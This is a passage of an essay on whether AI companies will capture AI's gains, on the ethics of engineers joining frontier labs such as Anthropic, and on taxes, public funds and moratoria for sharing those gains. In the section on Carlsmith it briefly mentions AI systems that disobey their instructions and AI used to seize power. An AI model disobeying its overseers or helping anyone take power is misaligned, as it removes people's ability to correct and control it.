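Amodei accepts much of the argument from capture. He warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the economy could get stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality". If AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, he favors long-term income support for much of the workforce, which governments could fund through taxes on AI companies or higher capital gains taxes. He also worries that AI companies might capture the state, and compares them to the East India Company. He thinks neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

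These are significant concessions from the head of a company that would pay the taxes. But Anthropic has so far used its influence mostly on safety. SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws that Anthropic supported deal mainly with disclosure, testing and accidents. SB 53 also started the planning for a public computing center, which could widen access a little, but none of these laws gives the public a share of AI profits. In June, Anthropic published a policy framework on job losses and promised substantial money to promote it, but Congress has not acted on it.

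Meanwhile the company has become an incumbent itself. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd estimates that its revenue has been growing about tenfold each year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. Karpf points out that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his company was winning it and preparing to go public. Amodei may be entirely sincere, as Karpf allows, but a slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would benefit the leader most. A commentator in Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said rules should exempt smaller companies that aren't at the frontier. But such exemptions, like the lighter rules Aguirre proposes, wouldn't help a startup trying to catch up with Anthropic.

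Success on safety can even make capture worse. If customers and governments trust one company's systems more than its competitors', they will give it more of their business and secrets. Its founders may have pledged to give away most of their wealth, as Anthropic's have, but they would still choose where the money went.

Some proposals for handling the most dangerous models would also concentrate access. Mills reports that one idea under discussion is to keep the best systems inside the top AI companies and let outsiders benefit only through selected products. That might prevent criminals from using them, but it would also leave a few companies with abilities nobody else had. Anthropic's answer that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" is correct about accidents, but it doesn't address the power a company would gain from being the only user.

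The citizen from the race example shows how much premise (e) matters. She valued survival at 0.3 if her own country's leaders dominated and at 0.5 if power was mixed. Suppose a safer builder raises the chance of survival in a race from 50% to 70%.

| What happens | Chance of survival | Value of survival for the citizen | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race without the safer builder | 50% | 0.3 | 0.15 |
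| The builder makes AI safer | 70% | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| The builder makes AI safer and spreads power | 70% | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Joint restraint that keeps power mixed | 90% | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Joint restraint under one dominant authority | 90% | 0.2 | 0.18 |

If she had to support either the builder or a campaign for restraint that kept power mixed, her choice would depend on the campaign's chance of success, since a failed campaign would leave her with the original race. She should choose the campaign over a builder that only made AI safer if its chance of success was above 20%, and over a builder that also spread power if it was above 67%. But she should prefer even a builder that only made AI safer to restraint under a dominant authority. In practice she might not have to choose, because a company can build AI and campaign for restraint at the same time, as Anthropic says it is doing.

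### Evidence that the influence is worth its cost

Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators is a useful test of its influence over the industry. If rivals gave evaluators the same access within a year or two, before any law required it, that would be good evidence of a race to the top. If none did, Anthropic would have shown only that it was willing to accept more scrutiny than they were. Evaluators could also compare how fast safety and capabilities research advance inside each company and publish the full results. A company whose safety research kept falling behind would be adding to the danger, whatever its intentions.

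A company would have to hold back a valuable model for months while a competitor released a similar one to show that it keeps promises that cost it money. It would also have to let outsiders confirm the reason for the delay and the likely loss of revenue. A short delay that cost little would be much weaker evidence. Carlsmith is wary of any argument for Anthropic that depends on the company doing the right thing even when that would cripple its business. He thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should leave the race altogether and publish its safety research for everyone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

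Laws that moved money or control away from the company that backed them would be evidence that the company can influence who benefits. According to 凤凰网, Amodei says that when he really wants a bill to pass, he reads every word twice, spends weeks in Washington talking to members of Congress, and probably publishes the text. He has promised to lobby in person over the coming months. If he put that much work into a tax on AI companies or a public stake in them, and it became law, people who fear capture would have a strong reason to want a company like his at the frontier.

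## What an individual developer may do

Whether an AI company does more good than harm doesn't settle whether one more engineer should work there. In Williams' *Against Utilitarianism*, a chemist called George faces a similar choice. He has just finished his doctorate and can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which puts a strain on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist replies that the research will go on without George, and that the person who would get the post instead has no such scruples and would do the research faster.

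If only consequences matter, George should take the job, because his family would have an income and the research would go more slowly. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) summarizes two objections to this reasoning by the British philosopher Bernard Williams. The first is that it makes George responsible for what his rival would do as well as for what he does himself. The second is that it threatens his integrity, since opposing chemical warfare would hardly be one of his deepest commitments if he had to drop it whenever somebody else's plans changed which choice had the best consequences.

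Integrity can also justify an engineer in refusing a job at an AI company, but much depends on what she objects to. George objects to the weapons themselves. Someone who accepts the argument from capture may admire the technology and object only to who will profit from it or control it. She is more like a doctor offered a job at a hospital that treats only the rich. If she has spent years campaigning for a fairer economy, she could still betray what she cares about most by taking the job, though she would give up less if she merely finds the owners' wealth distasteful. In either case, preserving her integrity does not help the people who will miss out on the benefits.

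Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003) argues that people can care too much about keeping their hands clean. In another of Williams's cases, soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives but will free 19 of them if a visitor shoots one. If the visitor couldn't bring himself to do it, Glover would think a fine trait had too strong a hold on him. But if he refused because he had read Williams and wanted to preserve his integrity, 19 other people would die for the sake of that integrity. Glover adds that we can admire a person's character and still think she made the wrong choice.

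### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The older chemist is relying on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if you did not. Politicians defend weapons sales to brutal governments in a similar way. Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*. Glover points out that this defense would also excuse a hired killer, since somebody will always take that job. But Glover judges actions mainly by their consequences, so he can't reject the defense just because it excuses terrible things.

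He replies that people who use this argument have usually counted too few consequences. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for research that does some good, while the rival who takes the job in her place would probably not have chosen work for that reason. Her refusal also makes weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues who know her, and she can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If she takes the job and plans to work as slowly as she can without losing it, she will have to deceive people constantly, and the habit may spread to the rest of her life.

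These side effects don't always outweigh the benefits of accepting. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family, little money and almost no chance of other work, whose refusal would influence hardly anyone. George is in much the same position, but most people with an offer from a frontier AI company are not, because other employers want their skills.

Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer would add 10 units of progress toward superintelligence each year, and each unit does one unit of harm. If the company would otherwise hire someone who adds 9, refusing the job prevents only 1 unit of harm a year. But if she took the job, she might prevent some harm by noticing dangers and persuading colleagues to fix them.

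| Situation | Net harm if she joins | Net harm if she refuses | Which does less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The replacement adds 9 units, and neither prevents any harm | 10 | 9 | Refusing, by 1 |
| The replacement adds 12 units, and neither prevents any harm | 10 | 12 | Joining, by 2 |
| The company hires no replacement, and she prevents no harm | 10 | 0 | Refusing, by 10 |
| The replacement adds 9 units and prevents 1, while she prevents 4 | 6 | 8 | Joining, by 2 |
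| As above, but there is only a 50% chance of a replacement | 6 | 4 | Refusing, by 2 |
| A replacement is certain, but she could prevent 3 units by working elsewhere | 6 | 5 | Refusing, by 1 |

Suppose a developer would prevent 4 units of harm at the company and none elsewhere, while her replacement would prevent only 1. Joining then does less harm than declining only if the chance that someone else would take the job is above 75%.

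That chance may be lower than people assume. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, notes that many firms hire every qualified person they can find, so a new employee takes nobody's place. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) infers from AI companies' high salaries and fast hiring that they are short of talented people. It adds that a job offer suggests you would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. But AI does more of the research now than when 80,000 Hours last substantially revised this advice, in August 2024, so AI may do some of the work that an engineer refuses.

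Replaceability is a weaker defense for an engineer whose main concern is capture. A replacement who ignores safety makes an accident more likely, but doesn't necessarily make the owners richer or more powerful. Taking the job would reduce capture if the engineer used it to spread the gains more widely than the replacement would, but few engineers have any say in that. Otherwise, it would reduce capture only if she did the job less well than the replacement.

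An employee might say instead that her part is too small to matter. Glover answers with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. When they return a week later, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit thinks he has harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm.

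The same reasoning applies to risk. If a company with 4,000 employees raised the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would cause an expected 80 million deaths, or 20,000 per employee. If it lowered the chance by the same amount, each employee could take credit for saving 20,000 lives on average.

### Taking part without making a difference

The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks people can share responsibility for what a group does even if they make no difference to the result. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, discusses Kutz's example of the Allied airmen who bombed Dresden in 1945. No single airman changed the number of people who died, but each has a connection to those deaths that someone who stayed home in Iowa does not. If an airman felt no regret because the others would have killed just as many people without him, we would think something was wrong with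 him.

In Kutz's words, "I am accountable for what others do when I intentionally participate" in the wrong. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer 2018) describes two employees who Kutz thinks can't escape this principle. One is an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe that the company also uses them in land mines. The other, Miriam, has pacifist leanings but works in a university laboratory funded by the Defense Department. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes no sense unless she has accepted the department's goal as part of it.

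Pauer-Studer thinks this relies too much on psychology, since some people can deceive themselves without any discomfort. She asks whether an employee's description of her work as harmless is consistent with the organization's purposes and rules. By that standard, a researcher at an AI company couldn't say she had nothing to do with making its owners rich if her results helped them sell the product.

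Kutz's principle doesn't show how serious her complicity is. Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) offers a way to grade it, drawing partly on the experience of doctors in conflict zones. Their summary of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), distinguishes complicity from carrying out a wrong together, for which everyone involved bears full responsibility. An executive who decides to keep the profits from the public may bear that responsibility, while an engineer usually only contributes to what the executive does.

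How much blame a developer deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible she is for her own part, how much she contributes and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. According to Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a contribution counts for more the closer it is to the harm, and it also matters whether she can reverse it. Brock's *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation* (2016) quotes the minimum condition that she "knows, or should have known" that she would be helping. An engineer at Anthropic could hardly claim ignorance, since the company's CEO, Dario Amodei, has warned of "hyper-inequality".

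All of this assumes that capture is wrong. If the owners would take only what they were entitled to, the engineer would have nothing to be complicit in. If capture is wrong, her complicity depends on what she does at the company and what she owns.

| Role | Contribution to capture | Shared purpose | How easily she can stop or undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | Large and direct | High if she wants the company to win the race | She can resign, but the company keeps her work |
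| Safety research that makes a product easier to sell | Indirect but sometimes large | Low if she only wants to prevent accidents | If she can publish it, others benefit too |
| Policy work | Possibly large | Depends on which laws she promotes | She can resign, but a law may last for decades |
| Owning shares | Usually tiny | High, because she gains when the owners do | She can sell them or give them away, once she is free to |

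The line between capabilities and safety research is often blurred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind those people prefer. 80,000 Hours says that people widely regard this method as an alignment technique and that it has helped to control models, but that it has arguably also sped up the whole field. It also made chatbots much easier to sell. A researcher who invented the next such method might enrich the owners more than an engineer who made training slightly cheaper, even if she never thought about money.

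Policy staff are among the few employees who could directly reduce capture, for example by persuading the company to support a tax on its own profits. They could also increase it by drafting an exemption that protects the company. 80,000 Hours thinks these staff often do useful work but warns of a conflict of interest, because they help write the rules for their own employer and its competitors.

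Owning shares in her company can change what an employee wants. If she owns $2 million of them, a pause that cut the company's value by 30% would cost her $600,000. Promising the shares to charity doesn't entirely remove the conflict of interest, since a pause would then take money from causes she cares about.

Lepora and Goodin think complicity is always wrong in one respect but can still be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. One of their examples is Oskar Schindler, who made armaments for the Nazi regime but also employed more than 1,200 Jewish workers who would otherwise have been deported and almost certainly killed. An engineer who defends her job in this way needs to say whom she is helping, how, and why she couldn't help them without that job.

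### Carlsmith's decision to join

Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the description of how Claude should think and behave. He believes that a powerful system could cause a catastrophe while obeying its instructions, if the instructions were bad enough. But he concedes that most of the risk from misalignment may come from systems that disobey their instructions, whatever those say. He also expects the document to affect other dangers, including people using AI to seize power. He thinks his background in philosophy suits the work, and he wanted to see first-hand what he had been writing about.

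The part about people seizing power is the most relevant to the problem of capture. If Claude refused to help even Anthropic's leaders take over, its refusal would limit what they could do until they retrained it. Carlsmith's job may therefore be one of the few technical jobs that could make control of AI less concentrated.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, but he doesn't rest his decision to work there on that view. A new employee should expect by default to strengthen whatever her organization is doing. If that is harmful, she needs a specific reason to believe her work will have the opposite effect. Even then, it might be wrong to take part. Carlsmith doesn't try to settle that question in general, but he has a fairly strong intuition that some safety researchers he knows are right to work at AI companies.

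He also worried about losing his independence. Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there, and could otherwise publish his views as long as he made clear they were his own. He plans to keep in touch with people who disagree with the company and to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave.

One reader replied that Carlsmith's essay reads as a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic. The reader thought he had overlooked the option of working against the AI race, perhaps as a lobbyist or diplomat for an international treaty. Another reader answered that Carlsmith weighed the objections differently, which may be so. But the first reader is right that the comparison with other jobs matters, because showing that a job does some good isn't enough if the same person could do more good elsewhere. Carlsmith chose not to publish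 the details of how he compared his options.

Other critics asked why he would accept shares. They argued that he might one day need to advise against releasing a model, and that he shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by doing so. He took the objection seriously but decided to accept the shares for now, partly so that he could donate money and partly for his own security, freedom and family. He may give them up later, but that becomes harder as they become more valuable. Some of Anthropic's defenders think that friends and colleagues influence people's judgment more than money does. If they are right, giving up the shares would solve only part of the problem, though the easier part.

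### Advice to other engineers

80,000 Hours recommends some jobs at frontier AI companies that directly reduce the risk of catastrophe, such as safety research, writing a company's safety policies and protecting models from theft. It advises people to avoid most other jobs there, including capabilities research, sales, marketing and human resources, unless they trust the company enough to feel "awesome" about helping it succeed. It also suggests work elsewhere, such as at government institutes, universities and nonprofits like METR.

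80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president. But its advice doesn't obviously serve Anthropic, since it would keep many people out of most jobs there.

The advice is about catastrophe, and some of it doesn't apply to the worry that the already powerful will capture AI's benefits. For example, 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial no matter how responsible the company is. Good security keeps a model away from criminals and hostile governments, but it also helps the owners keep it to themselves.

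Some critics tell engineers to refuse every job at a frontier company, including the safety jobs. They argue that safety research there mostly helps the company sell its next model and gives it an excuse to keep going. They also doubt that a new employee could warn the public effectively. Senior staff see the most sensitive information, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and no single piece of evidence may be clear enough to persuade outsiders. Anyone these companies would hire as a researcher can probably gain experience by doing good research elsewhere. Hoping to be better than one's replacement is also a poor reason to join if campaigning for laws and treaties would achieve more.

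These critics are too pessimistic about warnings from inside the companies. Much of what the public knows about dangerous unreleased models comes from people with inside knowledge, such as those who spoke to Mills. But the companies already employ many people who might speak out, so being able to do the same is a weak reason to join. The critics' claim about safety research is harder to judge. Some of this research clearly helps to sell products, but a method that prevents a disaster may be worth having even if it also makes the companies' owners richer.

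### When the reason for joining no longer applies

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because he feared that Germany would build one. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes him as saying he convinced himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to deter the Germans from using theirs. He never imagined that the Allies should use it, even against Germany.

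In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat describes how this reason stopped holding. In March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviets were then allies and were losing thousands of people a day fighting Germany. Late that year, it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

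Other scientists had joined for the same reason but stayed. The explanation Rotblat heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off the question of controlling it until peace came. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Most, he says, had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

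Rotblat's departure didn't stop the bomb. It also had little chance of influencing his colleagues in the way Glover hopes a refusal will, because the head of intelligence at Los Alamos insisted that he not discuss his reasons. The official story was that he left because he was worried about his wife in Poland. His influence came later, when he campaigned against nuclear weapons and helped establish the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists met to discuss the danger.

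Before joining a company, an engineer should therefore find out what she could say if she left. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it. Carlsmith notes that Anthropic also used to have secret agreements of this kind, but has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones.

Rotblat could tell when his justification had lapsed because it depended on whether Germany was building a bomb. Someone who joins an AI company because others will build the technology anyway can look for similar facts. She might leave if her employer lobbied against binding limits that its main rivals had accepted, or released a model that its safety team considered too dangerous. If she is worried about capture, she might leave if the company kept its best model to itself for more than a year, or fought a tax that it had promised to support.

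Before she starts the job, an engineer should write down the conditions under which she would leave. Carlsmith says he would have a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing publicly as he wants to, and he hopes to leave if he concludes that joining was a mistake. The first condition is useful because he would probably notice if it came true. The second is less reliable because the job could change his mind about what counts as a mistake. An engineer could give her list to a friend outside the industry and keep enough savings to live on for a year. If one of the conditions came true and she wanted to rewrite it, the friend could ask whether she would have accepted the new version before she owned any shares.

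## What citizens may demand: a halt or a share

Most people will never be in a position to refuse a job at an AI company, but many can vote, speak at a planning meeting and, for now, go on strike. If their only complaint is that the powerful will take the gains from AI, they could demand a share of those gains instead of a halt. Premise 4 of the argument from capture is that no alternative would do better than opposition, and that premise is false if people can get a large enough share and keep it.

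### Ways to share the gains

Governments could tax AI companies' profits, their shareholders' gains or the use of AI. The choice matters a lot if profits are thin. Goldstein and Salib imagine a 2045 in which four AI companies take in $40 trillion a year but keep only $400 billion as profit. A 50% tax on those profits would raise $200 billion, or $25 for each of eight billion people. A 5% tax on the companies' revenue would raise $2 trillion, or $250 each. The companies couldn't absorb that with profit margins of 1%, so their customers would pay most of the tax through higher prices.

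A government could also own part of the companies. In June 2026, Sanders introduced a bill to put half the stock of the largest American AI companies into a public fund through a one-time tax. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a 5% annual dividend would give every American more than $1,000. Someone with $10,000 of AI stock in her pension would lose half of it and need about five years of payments to make up the loss. The fund would share control as well as income. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it thought harmful.

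The payments would rise and fall with the stock market. A crash in November wiped out about $3 trillion, according to *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026), which attributes it more to doubts about revenue than to fear of regulation. The research firm Gartner had estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion from it. If the fund's shares lost 30% of their value, the payment would drop to about $720. Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, so it would lose none of its own money, but families who relied on the payments would have less to spend.

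One policy analyst told The Center Square that the plan was "nutty", and others warned that it would drive AI work abroad. In June it had no cosponsors, according to Fortune (2026). Proposals for smaller stakes have more powerful supporters. President Trump has also proposed public ownership of part of the AI companies, though Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that no legal mechanism for it existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that leading AI companies each give a public fund 5% of their equity, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. At OpenAI's valuation of $850 billion, a 5% stake in the company would be worth about $125 per American. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, each person would get about $6 a year.

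In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders suggest that AI's owners might welcome a public stake in their companies, because a government that owned much of Nvidia would gain whenever Nvidia did and would be tempted to relax regulations and suppress competition. They think that owning oil stocks has made Norway's government slower to act on climate change. They would rather tax data centers' energy use or the tokens that models process.

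A tax creates some of the same temptation, since a government that gets a tenth of its revenue from AI will want AI to grow. But a shareholder gains when a company can overcharge its customers, while a tax on tokens raises the most money when AI is cheap and people use a lot of it. Taxes are therefore easier to combine with wide access.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose that public institutions build and run an AI system, which would give the public some control and set a standard that private companies would have to match or beat. Switzerland has made a start with Apertus, a language model built by its universities and public servants. Apertus performs worse than the best commercial models, so for now it gives the public access to a weaker product. A public system would need far more money to give people an alternative to the frontier companies.

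Companies can also commit in advance to sharing their profits. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies sign a contract to donate part of their profits if those profits reach a substantial fraction of world output. Suppose a company promises nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% of profits between 1% and 10%. World output is about $110 trillion, so these thresholds are $110 billion, $1.1 trillion and $11 trillion. If the company made $3.3 trillion, it would owe about $10 billion from the middle band and $440 billion from the top one, or about $56 for every person on Earth.

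Such a promise costs a company little today, because it will probably never earn that much. But the clause could fail to share anything even in a world that AI companies dominated. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, each company makes $100 billion while world output is $672 trillion. No company would reach even the lowest threshold, although each would be immensely powerful.

Founders' pledges to give away their wealth usually leave the founders in charge. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), an article in Fortune, explains that they can give away that equity and still hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters other than electing the board. If one founder's stake were worth $10 billion, the causes she chose would receive $8 billion, and she would keep the same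 say in the company.

| Instrument | Shares income? | Shares access? | Shares control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on profits or AI use | Yes, while the tax lasts | Only if the money pays for it | No |
| Public fund with voting shares | Yes | Only if the fund votes for it | Yes, through the people who manage the fund |
| Public stake without votes | Yes | No | No |
| Windfall Clause | Only if profits are enormous | Only if donations pay for it | No |
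| Publicly run AI system | Not directly | Yes | Yes, but only over that system |
| Founders' giving pledge | Yes, with recipients the founders choose | Only if donations pay for it | No |

People who object only to how income is divided have more policy options than those worried about domination. Even voting shares would help people who fear domination only if the fund's managers answered to the public.

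### Promises that may not last

A share is worth much less if the owners can stop paying it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) why powerful people often can't make a believable promise to share. When the poor are organized and threaten revolution, the rich would rather pay them than face one. But once the threat passes, the rich have no reason to keep paying. The poor know this, so they may reject a deal that would be better for both sides than a revolution.

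This is a commitment problem, which means that a promise is hard to trust when whoever makes it will later be strong enough to break it. Acemoglu and Robinson think it helps explain why elites in nineteenth-century Europe extended the vote instead of just handing out money. People who can vote can set taxes in calm years as well as in a crisis.

Advanced AI could make the problem worse, because the public's power might fade and never return. Suppose the owners promise the public $2 trillion a year. If they stopped paying now, people could cost them $3 trillion a year by striking and voting for new restrictions, so the owners keep their word. If AI reduces the public's power by a fifth each year, that cost would fall to $2.4 trillion after one year and $1.92 trillion after two. From then on, selfish owners would save money by stopping. The public should therefore value the promise as two payments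 rather than a permanent income.

Governments might become less dependable too. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or the wider elite, and so take more of the country's output for itself. Hart-Landsberg (2026), in *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance*, argues from a socialist position that the American government already serves the industry's owners. He lists the corporate tax cuts, data center subsidies and favorable trade policies they have won from a president who largely shares their agenda. If he is right, a promise the government must enforce is weak even before AI replaces anyone.

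But the $2 trillion example assumes the public has no other protection. The owners need courts to protect their property from one another, and a court that let them cancel the public's shares might let a rival cancel theirs. People who lose their jobs also keep their votes. These protections could last for decades in a healthy democracy, though voters don't always get what they were promised. Alaska, which Sanders's office cites as a model, has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor vetoed about half the money, so residents received about $1,000 instead of $2,000, and the state's highest court allowed the veto.

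### Bargaining while people have leverage

Conditional opposition means opposing development until stated terms are met. The main argument for it is that if the public's leverage is going to fade, people should use it now. Promises made under pressure could be broken later, so opponents should try to get something immediately that would be hard to take back, such as voting shares or a legal power to shut down data centers.

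Bostrom and colleagues argue that incumbents might agree to share early because nobody yet knows which company or country will win. A first million dollars usually improves someone's life more than a tenth million, so even a rich investor might prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on owning everything. The same is true of power. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own lives than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's. This reason to share lasts only until somebody wins, because the winner no longer needs insurance against losing.

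Local governments have leverage because data centers need land and permits. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion, according to AI Policy Bulletin (2026). The European Union wants to triple its data center capacity within five to seven years. The Bulletin also describes a proposal by Salvatore d'Ambrosio to give the EU towns that host data centers a voice, a share of the benefits and commitments they could enforce.

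How much a town can demand depends on the company's next-best site. If building in the town would save the company $50 million compared with building in the next county, the town can ask for up to that much. If the two sites are equally good, it can ask for almost nothing. But if every county in the country insisted on the same terms, the limit would be the extra cost of building abroad, which could be billions.

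People also have leverage because AI companies want their data. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users form organizations to negotiate over their data, much as unions negotiate over wages. These organizations could demand payment and limit how companies use the data. Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation alone would be enough, partly because AI companies have so much political influence, but they do want governments to make clear that this kind of bargaining doesn't break antitrust law.

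Data is another kind of leverage that people should use soon. Withholding it would work best for people who keep producing something new, such as reporters and scientists. It is less promising for someone whose old blog posts the companies have already copied. As Goldstein and Salib argue, developers also increasingly train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, so withholding other data may matter less every year.

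A threat to halt AI works only if the companies believe it. They have reason to believe a worker who would be $29,000 a year better off under a halt. But a worker who would gain $1,000 a year from unrestricted AI, even with no special share, would lose money by carrying out the threat, so a company that knows this can wait for her to give in.

Legislators can make the threat of a halt more believable by imposing the halt first. Under the U.S. Senate moratorium bill, construction could resume only after Congress had met the bill's terms and expressly ended the halt. The companies would then have to persuade Congress to act, and supporters could maintain the halt just by blocking action.

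The halt must also hurt the companies. MacCarthy and Klaus think slower construction might help AI developers by making them concentrate on useful applications. If so, companies that had planned too many data centers might give up very little to have the moratorium lifted. Owners of existing data centers might even prefer that the moratorium stay in place.

Rival countries are a more serious difficulty. A company that can build abroad has less reason to accept terms at home, and voters may fear losing the technology to a hostile state. The moratorium bill would try to prevent this by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. That could slow countries that depend on American chips, but China makes some of its own. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office noted when it announced the bill that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had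 both spoken in favor of slowing down or pausing if others did too. Such statements require little of them until other countries agree, but campaigners can hold them to what they said.

Even if the companies accepted the terms, a later government could revoke them. One Congress can't bind the next, so a new majority could repeal a tax on AI companies after they had built their data centers, and the public would lose its share.

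The two sides could reduce this risk by trading in stages. The government might license a tenth of the planned data centers each time the companies handed over a tenth of the agreed shares. If the companies stopped after the third stage, the public would keep the shares it had received, and seven-tenths of the data centers would remain unbuilt. This would protect the companies too, because they could start building before they had handed over all the shares. After the last stage, however, the public would again depend on courts and elections.

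### What the Luddites wanted

The Luddites were English textile workers who tried to bargain over machines. Their movement began in 1811 among Nottinghamshire stocking knitters, who worked on a kind of machine that was already more than 200 years old. The knitters objected mainly to employers who used it to make shoddy stockings, hired untrained workers and cut pay. They often spared the machines of employers who paid the customary rates. Skidelsky (2023), in *How to Prevent an AI Apocalypse*, instead describes the Luddites as handloom weavers who destroyed the power looms that threatened their livelihoods.

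Many of the Luddites were therefore closer to conditional opponents than to enemies of technology. Peaceful requests had achieved little. In 1808, for example, cotton weavers had asked Parliament, for which hardly any of them could vote, to set a minimum wage, and it had refused. When the attacks began, some Nottinghamshire employers raised their rates. But the government sent thousands of soldiers and in 1812 made machine-breaking punishable by death. The authorities hanged some leaders and sent others to Australia.

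In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimates how British workers fared during industrialization. He uses real wages, which are wages adjusted for changes in prices.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |
| Whole period, calculated from the rows above | 177% | 150% |

Defenders of new technology can cite the whole period, in which wages rose almost as much as output. If the Luddites had stopped mechanization for good, their great-grandchildren would have been much poorer. Critics can cite the first 60 years, which was longer than most working lives. If wages had kept up with output, they would have been about 30% higher in 1840. Some workers also did much worse than the averages show. According to Skidelsky, 250,000 handloom jobs disappeared between 1820 and 1860.

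Historians disagree about how slowly wages grew. Gregory Clark, for example, has estimated that they rose faster than Allen thinks. Even if Allen is right, it is disputed whether workers could have had a larger share without delaying the later gains. In his account, high profits paid for the new machines and workers saved very little, so heavy taxes on profits might have slowed industrialization. Such taxes could also slow AI development if AI companies invest most of what they earn. But a public fund could reinvest its dividends in AI, as private owners do, while tax revenue spent on immediate payments would not be reinvested.

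The economist David Ricardo agreed with workers that machinery could harm them, at a time when handloom weavers were losing their trade. In the 1821 edition of his *Principles of Political Economy*, he wrote that their opinion was "not founded on prejudice and error". But he thought it unsafe for a country to discourage machinery, because the owners would take their capital abroad and leave even less work at home. People make the same objection to Sanders's fund.

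British wages caught up partly because the new industries needed workers. Skidelsky contrasts these workers with horses, whose numbers fell sharply once trains and motor vehicles could do their work. If advanced AI could do nearly everything people do, the recovery after 1840 would be a poor guide to the future. Workers also gained political power in the late nineteenth century, when Parliament gave most men the vote. Wages had begun to catch up before then, so the vote can't explain the whole recovery, but it did help workers defend their gains.

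### Opposition in 2026

Many of today's campaigns have goals that a share of the money wouldn't satisfy. Food & Water Watch's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a letter that the environmental group asks supporters to send to Congress, endorses the ban proposed by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It argues that the industry is out of control, that AI could wipe out humanity and that data centers are ruining communities. It doesn't ask for any of the profits. In November, Schlosberg and Jones (2026) made the group's case in *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI*, citing threats to the economy, democracy and the planet.

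The Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy, which opposes endless economic growth, has proposed a Limits to AI Act. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) presents the act as a way to limit both AI's danger to humanity and its demand for energy and water. Some data centers can already draw two gigawatts, enough for 1.6 million homes. A dividend from AI profits wouldn't reduce that demand, and it would give its recipients a reason to want more data centers.

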